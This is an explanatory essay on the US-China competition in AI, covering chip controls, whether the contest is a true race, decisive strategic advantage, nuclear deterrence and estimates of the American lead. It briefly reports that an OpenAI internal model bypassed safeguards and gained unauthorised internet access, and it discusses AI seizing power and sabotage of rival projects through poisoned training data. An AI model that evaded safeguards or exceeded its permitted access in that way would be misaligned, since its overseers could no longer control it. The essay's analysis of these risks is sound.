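# The race for transformative AI: competing laboratories, the United States and China, and whether it matters who leads

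## The competitors and the question that divides them

A small number of companies, nearly all American or Chinese, are racing to build transformative AI, meaning artificial intelligence that changes the economy and the balance of power at least as much as the industrial revolution did. The governments of the United States and China also compete, through plans, purchases and controls on the chip trade. Observers disagree about how far this is a race in the strict sense, where the reward depends on arriving before the others and not only on how well one does. They disagree more sharply about whether it matters who comes first, or whether the speed and care with which anyone proceeds matter more.

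### Basic terms

Whether an AI is transformative depends on its effect on the world, whatever it scores on tests. No system has yet had an effect on the scale of the industrial revolution, though President Trump drew the comparison at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in November 2026, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). Superintelligence is a stronger notion and means AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual work. But the White House now prefers to call all AI "super intelligence", or SI, and said in September that China's president, Xi Jinping, had agreed to the term, as CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported. A "super intelligence chip" in an American regulation is therefore an ordinary AI chip.

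A frontier laboratory is a company or institute that trains models at or near the highest level of capability. Training begins with pre-training, in which a model learns its basic abilities from a very large body of data. Developers then shape the model for particular tasks and standards of conduct in post-training.

Loss of control means that AI systems act against their developers' intentions and nobody can correct them any longer. When a model gets around a restriction and its developers shut it down, they have had a warning but still have control. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the laboratory Anthropic, thinks the danger depends heavily on what developers do, including how carefully they train a model, how well they can look inside it, and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). All of that takes safety time,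 which is time to test, secure and correct systems before more capable ones arrive.

Compute is the computing power that developers use to train and run models. It comes from thousands of specialised chips housed in data centres, and the American company Nvidia is the leading designer of these chips. Developers can buy the chips or rent them over the internet, an arrangement regulators call remote access. Export controls are laws that forbid sending certain goods abroad without a government licence, and the United States applies them to advanced AI chips bound for China.

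Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. A developer can do this with a rival's model by asking it many questions and training its own model to give similar answers. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling its models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and 16 million exchanges.

### The companies

The five leading American companies are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Google, which builds its Gemini models through its subsidiary Google DeepMind; Meta, which owns Facebook; and xAI, Elon Musk's company, also called SpaceXAI. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a passage in which Amodei judges that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

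These are businesses with very large costs. Anthropic listed its shares on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 and raised $81.3 billion, a record for a stock market listing, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Two months earlier, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei had conceded that commercial incentives can feed a race to the bottom that makes the risks worse. His company's stated answer is to build at the frontier anyway and get companies to compete on safety. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that this also leads other laboratories to race towards superintelligence, and that Anthropic's own standard of care is still far too low.

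Chinese AI companies differ in how they are funded. Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, Tencent, which makes Hunyuan, TikTok's parent company ByteDance, the search company Baidu and the phone maker Xiaomi can all fund AI from their large existing businesses. DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Zhipu, which trades abroad as Z.ai, have no such businesses to draw on. They are unprofitable and must keep releasing new models to raise money, according to the Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*. They therefore have little room to delay, even if their government wants them to. They are also small. At the end of 2025, DeepSeek had a twentieth of Anthropic's staff, according to Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*.

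### The two governments

Washington's main tool is control over chips. Since 2022 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has restricted exports of advanced computing chips to China and to companies headquartered there, wherever they operate, according to *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026), from the law firm Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney. But BIS had earlier advised that a firm renting out computing capacity ships nothing to its customer and so falls outside the export rules. *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), an alert from the law firm WilmerHale, cites that guidance and describes the position of Chinese customers as unsettled. Chinese developers meanwhile built sophisticated operations for training models abroad. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think-tank, estimates that remote access accounts for nearly a quarter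 of China's compute and smuggled chips for another fifth, according to Hindustan Times.

In mid-November 2026 BIS (2026) announced a rule to stop Chinese and other restricted companies from getting round the controls by renting computing power from data centres in third countries. The rule took effect on 19 November. Exporters now need a licence to supply chips to a data centre that provides significant compute to such companies. They also need one to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, where the government sees a risk of diversion, though Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes an exclusion for qualifying American-owned buyers. The same rule repealed the AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden administration scheme for licensing chip exports worldwide. BIS stated, unusually, that the Treasury and the National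 Security Council had directed and written the text, and WilmerHale reads this as a sign that agencies disagreed over whether to issue it.

At home, the American government has mostly tried to avoid hindering the companies, and in 2025 the second Trump administration began removing regulatory barriers. That year Trump joined OpenAI, Oracle, the Japanese investor SoftBank and the investment firm MGX to announce Stargate, a joint venture that plans to invest $500 billion in data centres by 2029. The Pentagon is also a customer. Its Project Maven, started in 2017, uses machine learning to pick out people and objects in drone video.

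Beijing works through plans and state backing, and it also restricts the chip trade. It has in effect blocked imports of Nvidia's H200, a less advanced chip that Washington has approved for sale in China, to push developers towards domestic alternatives, Hindustan Times reports. Both governments are therefore restricting the same trade, Washington by limiting exports and Beijing by limiting imports. Huawei took about a fifth of the Chinese market for AI processors in 2025, roughly double its share two years before, but SMIC, the state-backed manufacturer on which it relies, still cannot make the most advanced chips. As of 2021, most of the Chinese military's suppliers of AI equipment were private technology companies rather than state arms makers, which is one reason why outsiders find it hard to separate Chinese companies from the Chinese state.

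### How the contest came about

In 2017 China's government published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, with a domestic industry worth about $150 billion by then. In 2022 the United States imposed its chip controls, and OpenAI released ChatGPT, which set off a rush of competing products. OpenAI released the more capable GPT-4 in 2023, which prompted Google and others to hurry out their own models.

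Then, in January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a model that anyone could download. Minval Politika's *Foreign Affairs*, a Russian-language retelling of an article in the American journal of that name, describes the model as comparable with the leading American ones. DeepSeek had trained powerful models with a fraction of the compute its American rivals used, which cast doubt on the assumption that chip controls would keep China well behind. Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research institute GovAI, thinks many people in Washington have still not recovered from the shock.

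The argument in 2026 has been about slowing down. In September Amodei called for pacing, which means advancing capabilities more slowly than is technically possible so that safety work can keep up. The same month, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of most of its capable models after an internal model bypassed safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet; the company said the pause made it lose ground to competitors, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*.

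On 30 November both companies went further. Anthropic said it had put off pre-training its next model until at least January because of safety and security concerns (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). It also promised to wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable successors. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far superintelligent systems may exceed human intelligence, with safeguards in place before each successive threshold. They also asked for common industry standards, so that a company doesn't lose out to its rivals by taking longer over testing. Anthropic's delay is unilateral restraint, which leaves its rivals free to continue, while common standards would be joint restraint binding the main competitors.

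Governments have not gone as far. In September, Trump and Xi agreed to hold what the White House calls a Super Intelligence Dialogue, due to meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, and they have agreed on a direct channel for warning each other of serious incidents (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, and Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). None of this limits how fast anyone trains a model. Trump told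 the same summit that he opposed any "globalist regulation" of the technology, while Xi has spent the year calling for international cooperation and open-source AI. The dispute over chips remained unresolved, and The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* expected the next meeting to be at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

### Three questions in one

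Arguments about AI and China tend to conflate three questions, which are who is ahead, who should be ahead, and how fast anyone should develop AI.

Who is ahead can depend on what is measured. The usual measure is the lead, the number of months the follower needs to reach the leader's present capability, and common estimates put the American lead over China at between six months and a year. But Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* points out that Chinese developers are also competing on other kinds of progress.

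Benchmarks can't settle who ought to be ahead, because that depends on what a company, an elected government or a one-party state would do with the power, and on who could stop it. People also tend to leave out the question of how large a lead is enough. Qian asked this of people in Washington who wanted a bigger lead before any slowdown, and none seemed to have a clear answer.

The question of how fast to develop AI is about hazards and the time needed for safety work. Even a laboratory with no rivals would face it, since it would have to decide when to stop and test.

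The familiar argument that America cannot slow down because China is catching up depends on two further premises: that a Chinese lead would be worse than the accidents that haste makes more likely, and that slowing down would give China the lead. Someone can accept that China is catching up and reject either premise. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, does not want to lose to China either, but in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026) he argues that the United States should pause as soon as possible, try very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown, and resume only if China seems determined to race regardless. His reason is that the American lead is far shorter than the years of slowdown he thinks safety requires.

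People can also agree about who should lead but disagree about how fast to go. In Sputnik's *US Tug-Of-War to Slow AI Designed to Contain China* (2026), some Chinese experts say that both the American camp that wants to slow down and the one that refuses to stop aim to contain China. Sputnik is a Russian state outlet with an interest in that reading, but the observation still has some force. Amodei wants both slower frontier development and as large a democratic lead as possible, and Trump has said he resists new guardrails in order to preserve American leadership.

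Three answers dominate the debate. One is that the United States, or at least a democracy, must lead, because whoever first holds transformative AI may be able to dictate terms to everyone else, and an authoritarian state would use that power to dominate other countries and make its own rule permanent.

Another view is that who leads matters less than how quickly and carefully AI is developed. A system that nobody can correct is as dangerous in California as in Hangzhou, so on this view the priority is to secure enough time for safety work before each increase in capability, whoever makes it.

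The reply is that a leading developer can be careful only if it is well ahead. If its closest rival is two weeks behind, it loses first place by stopping for a month, but with a year's lead it can use part of that time for testing. On this view, anyone who wants caution should first want the leader to have a longer lead.

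## What makes a competition a race, and whether this one has a finish

Anyone who says that America must come first in AI assumes that the winner gets something the runner-up cannot have. Most competitions do not work that way, including several that people at the time thought were races.

### Rivals, a prize and a reward for arriving first

A competition is a race when rivals want the same prize and it goes to whoever arrives first. Suppose two developers build identical systems, one in March and the other in September. They were in a race that finished in March if the first developer gets nearly everything and the second can never win it back. If the second ends up about as well off as the first, they were competing on quality or price.

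Most markets lie somewhere in between. A company that releases a model first may gain customers, investors and staff, but a rival can take them away with a better or cheaper model a few months later. Arbel and Tokson, two law professors, argue in *The AI Race Isn’t Real* (2026) that AI products are mostly like this. Users switch easily between models, and they care about cost, speed and reliability as well as intelligence. Arbel and Tokson also see few network effects, such as the advantage a telephone network has when people join the one their friends use.

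Despite its name, an arms race usually has no finish. Each state tries to have stronger forces than the other, and the spending can continue for as long as both can pay. Being ahead matters throughout, especially if war breaks out.

In a security dilemma, states can end up in an arms race that none of them wanted. A state that arms only to protect itself can't prove this to its neighbours, so they arm in turn, and everyone is less safe than before. A government in a true race gains by going faster, but one in a security dilemma may gain more by reassuring its rival, so confusing the two is harmful.

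Competition in AI combines several of these contests. RAND (2026), an American research organisation, compares national competition in AI to a pentathlon of separate races. These include developing artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people at most intellectual work), turning AI into military power and adopting it throughout the economy.

### The bomb, the missile gap and electricity

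The contest to build the atomic bomb in the Second World War comes close to a pure race. In the Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?*, Sam Roggeveen argues that the war would surely have turned out differently if Germany, Japan or the Soviet Union had built the bomb first. The date mattered because the war was going to end soon, and a bomb finished after that could not have decided it. But Germany was never close to building the bomb that American scientists feared, and it surrendered two months before the first American test.

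Roggeveen thinks it less clear that coming second, third or fourth to the atomic bomb made much difference during the Cold War. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949, after only four years of American monopoly, and Britain, France and China followed. To make its monopoly permanent, the United States would have had to attack. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) recounts that Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that Washington seriously considered crippling the Chinese nuclear programme in the early 1960s. The United States did neither, which shows that a country can lose even an enormous lead if it is unwilling to do what keeping it would require.

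In the late 1950s American politicians warned of a missile gap in the Soviet Union's favour. By 1961 satellite photographs had shown that the Soviet Union had only a handful of long-range missiles and that the United States was ahead. By then the mistaken belief in a gap had helped to justify a large American build-up, and the Soviet Union responded with its own.

Electricity was hardly a race between countries. Inventors raced for patents, but a country gained little from having the first power station. The first commercial stations opened in the 1880s, but American factories saw most of the benefit only in the 1920s, after rebuilding their production lines around separate electric motors. *America is Running the Wrong AI Race* (Klaassen and McDonald, 2026) cites the political scientist Jeffrey Ding's argument that a country usually gains more from deploying a technology widely than from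 small improvements at the frontier.

If AI resembles electricity, a six-month lead in the best model is only modestly valuable. The case for treating AI like the atomic bomb in 1945 depends on the idea that the leader could gain a decisive strategic advantage.

### Why being first might be decisive

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals and keep them from catching up. Dominance that lasts only a year therefore doesn't qualify. Dan Wang, who writes about Chinese technology and whom Roggeveen quotes at length, traces the phrase to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*.

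Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish two degrees of dominance. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could subdue its adversaries in most ways but would still have to fear their nuclear weapons. If it had a "strategic monopoly", it would no longer fear those weapons and could do as it liked with its rivals, so only this second degree is a decisive advantage in the full sense.

In this scenario, AI becomes good enough to do AI research and then builds still better AI, so the developer that gets there first pulls away from the rest. That developer uses the resulting superintelligence to invent weapons, break into enemy systems or outproduce everyone else before its rivals can copy it, defend themselves or stop it. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who thinks a lead of "mere months" could then be decisive, even against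 nuclear deterrents.

Each step could fail, and the whole plan assumes that the superintelligence will obey. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) warns that such systems may have their own goals and seize power, in which case the state that built them would have won nothing. The paper also lists basic unanswered questions, such as how intelligent the AI would need to be and whether persuasion and propaganda could succeed without weapons.

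### Whether AI research speeds itself up

AI systems already do a good deal of AI research. Anthropic compared its models' research decisions with those of human researchers. Mythos Preview's decisions were better 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for the Claude models of 2025. But this help doesn't guarantee that progress will speed up, because discoveries get harder to make as a field advances.

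Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, worked out how strong the help would have to be. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Suppose a new model scores one point higher than the last. It makes researchers more productive, they find more efficient algorithms, and those algorithms make the next model better. If the next gain from this loop is larger than one point, progress accelerates even with no extra staff or computing power. If it is smaller, the effect fades. The condition is a product:

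return to research × boost to research from better models × boost to models from better algorithms > 1

The economists estimate the return to research from past growth. Research effort and algorithmic efficiency have each roughly tripled every year, so 1% more effort goes with about 1% more efficiency, and the return is about 1. Judging from past models, 1% more efficiency adds about 0.065 points to the index, so the boost to models is about 6.5. The boost to research must then exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, which means that each additional point of capability must make AI research at least 15% more productive.

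It probably hasn't done so yet. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not established that AI sped up engineers at all. Anthropic's staff have since reported that Claude makes them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% a point, compounded. The true boost to research is probably smaller, because Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and because it covers only human work, while research also depends on computing power for experiments.

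But 9% is an average over a period in which the boost was almost certainly growing, so the latest models may well be closer to the threshold. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute spent running internal coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months. That is evidence that the company finds AI much more useful in research than it did. It also means that research effort has been growing faster than the calculation assumes. If efficiency hasn't kept pace, the return to research is lower and the threshold is higher. The authors conclude that the loop doesn't yet sustain itself but appears to be strengthening, and that they can't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

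An acceleration could also be short. If a piece of software already runs at half its theoretical maximum efficiency, AI can at most double its efficiency. Computing power, data or human judgement may then limit further progress. Cunningham and colleagues also think AI is more likely to accelerate first in narrow skills that are easy to check, such as programming and mathematics, than in everything that matters to an economy or an army. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) adds that an improvement does not speed up research until developers have tested it, trained a new model with it and put that model to work. The longer this takes, the more slowly any acceleration appears.

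Even a self-sustaining acceleration would not by itself lengthen a lead measured in months. A follower that starts half a year behind and takes the same path stays half a year behind, but that half-year represents a growing difference in capability. At today's pace, with algorithmic efficiency tripling every year, a developer six months ahead is about 1.7 times as efficient as its follower. If the rate of growth tripled, efficiency would rise 27-fold a year, and a six-month lead would make the developer about five times as efficient. The advantage would still last only six months unless the leader used the time to do something its rival could not undo. This is why Dan Wang doubts that superintelligence would bring a decisive strategic advantage. He expects Chinese laboratories to follow closely if American ones reach it, so the advantage would have to be decisive at once.

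*Against racing to AGI* (2025) makes a similar point about weapons and strategy. A country with very advanced AI might defeat one that has only today's models, yet have no decisive advantage over one whose models are slightly behind.

### Whether the leader can keep and use its advantage

Followers don't have to discover everything for themselves. Google's researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first model to reason at length before answering. The company said little about how o1 worked, but competitors learned from the release that the approach was worth pursuing, and DeepSeek had a comparable model four months later. Arbel and Tokson conclude from such cases that a leader who speeds up often makes its competitors faster too. Drafting, the cyclists' term for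 riding in the slipstream of the rider in front, fits all the ways in which an AI developer advances faster because someone else is ahead.

Some technologies do not spread this easily. A few countries and companies have led for decades in stealth aircraft and in the machines that print the most advanced chips, because these depend on factories, huge investment and skills that nobody can write down. AI depends on such chips, so part of the American lead may be equally durable. A laboratory could also protect its lead by keeping its best model for its own research, which would give rivals no outputs to distil and no release to learn from. It would then have to keep out foreign spies, and Arbel and Tokson think security at American AI companies is often too weak for that.

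A better model also has to act on the physical world. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) responds to Amodei's warning that a Chinese lead would bring military domination by pointing out that someone must still mine the minerals, build the factories, make the drones and train the soldiers. China is strong in this respect. Klaassen and McDonald report that it employs about 105 million people in manufacturing, against 13 million in the United States, and uses more industrial robots than the rest of the world combined. In 2024 it generated more electricity than the United States, the European Union and India together. China could therefore trail in models and still be the first to use them on a large scale.

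Believers in a decisive advantage have two answers. One is that some weapons need no factories. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine a cyberweapon that suddenly destroys a country's critical infrastructure. A state could build and use such a weapon with little beyond software and chips. The other answer is that superintelligence would speed up all military invention, including the design of factories. That may be so, but the argument holds only if machines can invent a weapon quickly and people or robots can also build ten thousand of them quickly.

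Slow industrial production also hampers the defender. Construction of the first American Columbia-class submarine began in 2020 and is due to finish in 2031, and the navy plans to keep the class in service until late in the century. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) warns that if AI quickly found a way to defeat such submarines, there would be no time to replace them.

### Nuclear weapons

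Those submarines matter because they carry nuclear missiles, and a country that can still destroy its enemy's cities after being attacked is hard to dominate. Anyone trying to rule the world would have to overcome this nuclear deterrence, which is very difficult because even a first strike that destroyed 99% of a 500-warhead arsenal would still leave five warheads.

Hendrycks and colleagues describe how AI might nonetheless undermine deterrence. It could reveal where submarines are, find the mobile launchers that countries move around on land to protect them, or guide a missile defence good enough to stop any missiles that survived a first strike. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) also argues that a large AI lead could make a disarming first strike possible.

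Most of the specialists who have looked closely are more doubtful that AI could undermine nuclear deterrence. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, note that an attacker could bear retaliation only if a series of demanding technical conditions held. Rodriguez (2026), in *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won’t end nuclear deterrence*, interviews two specialists in technology and national security who think deterrence will probably survive. Arbel and Tokson say that many of China's nuclear systems are not connected to networks, which makes them hard to disable by hacking.

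AI could even strengthen deterrence. According to Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, the researcher Edward Geist argues that AI may be better at deceiving an enemy than at seeing through deception, so it would help a country hide its missiles. But the question is unsettled, and Hendrycks and colleagues count such a "fog of war machine" among the weapons that might destabilise deterrence.

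A commentary from the legal institute LawAI argues that the winner of the race to AGI won't rule the world if AGI leaves nuclear deterrence intact. It also argues that if AGI threatens deterrence, nuclear powers will take great risks to preserve it, which endangers everyone no matter who wins.

### Sabotage and preventive war

Hendrycks and colleagues disagree with the remaining assumption, that the loser will wait. A state whose rival is approaching superintelligence has reason to fear that the rival will lose control of the system, or will keep control and use it. They therefore expect states to disable threatening projects before completion, and call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after nuclear mutual assured destruction.

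The methods they describe escalate. Spies would first learn how the project works. Insiders or hackers could then quietly corrupt the training data or the model, so that it performed worse than its developers expected. Open cyberattacks on cooling systems or power plants would follow, and the last resort would be missile strikes on data centres or threats against targets unrelated to AI. Defence is difficult. Burying a large data centre would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one and push the total cost into the hundreds of billions of dollars, and it would not protect against a disloyal employee.

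They therefore argue against an American "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence, which an official commission had proposed to Congress. Satellites would easily spot the site, and China would be unlikely to do nothing while the United States prepared to dictate terms. They think a state that tries to win outright is likely to provoke an attack that stops it.

Mutual sabotage is an unreliable way to keep the peace, though. Everyone knows what a nuclear attack is, but nobody knows which training run must be stopped, and a spy's report on a rival's algorithms may be wrong. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* argues that the threat of sabotage probably wouldn't deter anyone and would commit each side to starting a war in ambiguous conditions. This seems right about deterrence, which works only if each side knows what it must not do. But sabotage could still happen, since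 a frightened government might attack even without a clear red line.

How likely the race is to lead to war is a matter of judgement. *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, a RAND paper, examines three scenarios and concludes that war is unlikely in absolute terms. It also finds that a preventive attack is more likely to come from a state that already has AGI and wants to remain the only one than from a state trying to stop a rival's monopoly. In a discussion of the paper, Import AI (2025), the newsletter of Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, argues that war becomes more likely if leaders believe in powerful AI, so people who advise governments may increase the danger by informing politicians about it.

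A government's belief that a decisive advantage is possible could be enough to lead to war, even if the belief is wrong. Bauschard cites a warning from FP Analytics, the research arm of the magazine *Foreign Policy*, that if Beijing believed American companies were close to AGI it might move against Taiwan or try to disrupt American AI before the advantage became lasting. He writes that an overwhelming American lead could make China think it was running out of time to act. Private companies are doing the work, but that would not reassure China much. When Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo mastered the board game Go, Chinese military researchers treated it as a sign of American state power.

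Patell and Guest propose that the United States address this fear through what they call restraint. It would promise never to use powerful AI to threaten another country's survival, even if it could, but it would not have to change the pace of development. Such a promise is hard to believe. The United States might gain so much from domination that losing its reputation, or whatever else it had staked on keeping its word, would seem trivial. Its leaders might also be replaced, or change their minds once they held so much power.

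Yet the promise may not have to be perfect. A rival that doubts whether a decisive advantage is possible, whether America will get one, and whether America would use it that way needs only some reassurance to decide against war. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy*, instead want the United States to make its AI industry harder to knock out, so that an enemy would gain less by attacking it. They consider the expectation of an overwhelming and lasting first-mover advantage a serious risk to American security in itself.

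### What Beijing wants

Chinese government documents suggest that China and the United States have different priorities, whereas all of this assumes that they want the same thing. The AI+ Initiative, Beijing's most comprehensive published AI plan, does not mention AGI or superintelligence, and concentrates on spreading AI through industry to help the economy and cope with an ageing population. The 15th Five-Year Plan, published in March 2026, says only that China will explore ways of developing general AI. The country's main economic planning agency has compared AI with the steam engine, electricity and the internet. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* gathers this evidence and adds that Beijing has not pooled the country's computing power, which a state serious about building AGI would have to do.

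Chinese scientists also disagree more among themselves about how to reach AGI. Many in Silicon Valley expect to reach it by training language models with ever more compute. Zhu Songchun, who runs a state-backed AGI institute in Beijing, and Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, argue that real general intelligence needs a body that can act in the physical world.

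The evidence on the other side is less complete but substantial. Beijing's 2017 plan aimed at world leadership, and the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI. Transformer replies that their investment is a fraction of what American companies spend, and compares the roughly $2 billion Zhipu has raised with the $13 billion Microsoft alone has put into OpenAI. But a company that cannot buy enough chips will spend less on them whatever its ambitions. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, says the policy of spreading AI through industry suits China's strengths. That policy is also what one would expect from a country making the best of a chip shortage.

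Public plans are also poor evidence of what a military or an intelligence service is doing in secret, and aims can change. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the American think-tank IAPS, predicts that China will follow American projects closely and learn most of what happens inside them. It also notes that influential people in China are more sceptical than their American counterparts that language models will lead to superintelligence. They might soon change their minds if an American laboratory proved them wrong.

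On present evidence, Chinese companies are chasing the frontier, while their government cares more about putting AI to use and has not staked its policy on reaching superintelligence first. The rivalry is still serious, because robots, drones and well-run factories are sources of power, and China could gain a great deal from AI without entering the race that Americans describe.

### How Washington came to see a race

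China's 2017 plan alarmed American officials, and companies soon used that alarm to argue against restrictions and for government funding. In 2017 Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One of those officials later concluded that it was a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, told senators that restrictions on technologies such as facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead. An article in Transformer traces the history from there, drawing on a forthcoming paper by the article's author, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and others.

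Military suppliers also pressed the Pentagon to spend more on AI because of China. Two of them, Palantir, which sells data software, and Scale AI, which prepares training data, won large contracts. The Pentagon's annual budget request for AI rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. In 2021 a national commission under Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, called for more military spending on AI and tighter controls on chip-making equipment. The Biden administration imposed its chip controls in 2022. As its officials came to think AGI might be close, they also came to think that whoever built it first might stay ahead permanently.

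From 2024, companies and investors began using the race with China to argue against regulation. A campaign site funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that a Californian bill requiring safety tests would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI's advice to the second Trump administration mentioned China more than 30 times, including in support of looser copyright rules. In January 2025 Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, took out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling Trump that America must win the "AI war". Within weeks he joined Schmidt and Hendrycks in warning against a bid for strategic monopoly.

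A claim can be true whatever the motives of the people making it, and the companies don't all want the same thing. Anthropic cites China as a reason to tighten chip controls, while Nvidia says America wins by selling its chips around the world. Since both companies use the argument to support opposing policies, it can't simply be a cover for one industry's interests. Transformer also discloses that its main funder is the foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy, which its article names among the influences on Biden's policy.

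Even officials in Washington have disagreed about where the finish is. Many of Biden's officials had AGI in mind. Trump's adviser Sriram Krishnan called the idea of imminent AGI a distraction, and David Sacks, then the White House's AI chief, said that winning meant a world that runs on American technology. That is a contest for market share, which a company can lose one year and recover the next. The Trump administration's AI plan is nevertheless titled "Winning the Race" and compares the contest with the space race, which did have a finish, the Moon landing.

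Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued early, in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), that talking about a race does harm even when no race exists. They argued that such talk makes cooperation look naive and caution look like defeat, and that it can persuade rivals to start racing. They distinguished these dangers from those of actually running a race and those of somebody winning it.

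Arbel and Tokson describe the same process as a security dilemma. Each side's investment looks aggressive to the other, which invests more in response, and both then point to the spending as proof that the race was real. The two countries have conflicting interests and would compete over AI whatever the contest was called, but there are signs that calling it a race matters. When the American plan came out in the summer of 2025, with a first sentence about a race for global dominance, a participant at an AI conference in Shanghai said the plan had made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety rules.

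## How far ahead the United States is

American AI models have led Chinese ones by about seven months on average since 2023, and most recent estimates range from four to nine months. In April 2026, Stanford University put the difference between the best American model and the best Chinese one at 2.7%. That small difference is compatible with a lead of several months, because the percentage compares the models' performance and the estimates in months measure how long Chinese models take to catch up.

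### The gap in months

The seven-month figure comes from Epoch AI, the research institute that produces the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch measures how long Chinese models take to match a given level after an American model reaches it. In data up to December 2025, the delay ranged from four to 14 months, and every model at the frontier was American.

Individual scores are less exact than the average suggests. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, released in September 2025, scored 145.3, just below the 146.8 of OpenAI's o3, released in April. But the confidence interval for Qwen3-Max runs from 139.8 to 153.2. At the bottom of that range it would be barely better than DeepSeek's R1 from January, and at the top it would beat GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December.

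Epoch also dates each model by its public release, which probably makes the gap look shorter than it is. An article in ChinaTalk, a newsletter about Chinese technology, points out that OpenAI and Anthropic often hold back their most capable models for months, while Chinese companies tend to rush theirs out. Suppose an American company finishes a model in March and releases it in June, and a Chinese company finishes and releases an equal one in December. The releases are six months apart, but the American company was nine months ahead. The article adds about two months to Epoch's average to account for this, though that figure is a personal estimate.

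The UK's AI Security Institute tested two Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, on cyber tasks. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro performed about as well as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier, NDTV reported in July 2026. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Epoch AI found that from January 2026 the best open-weight models trailed the best closed models by an average of four months, though that comparison leaves out closed Chinese models and includes open American ones.

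Moonshot's Kimi K3, released the same summer, matched the benchmark scores of models that American companies had released in the previous seven weeks, although the blogger scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, warns against taking its scores at face value. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* reports that a joint American and British government assessment placed Kimi K3 about six months behind in cyber capabilities.

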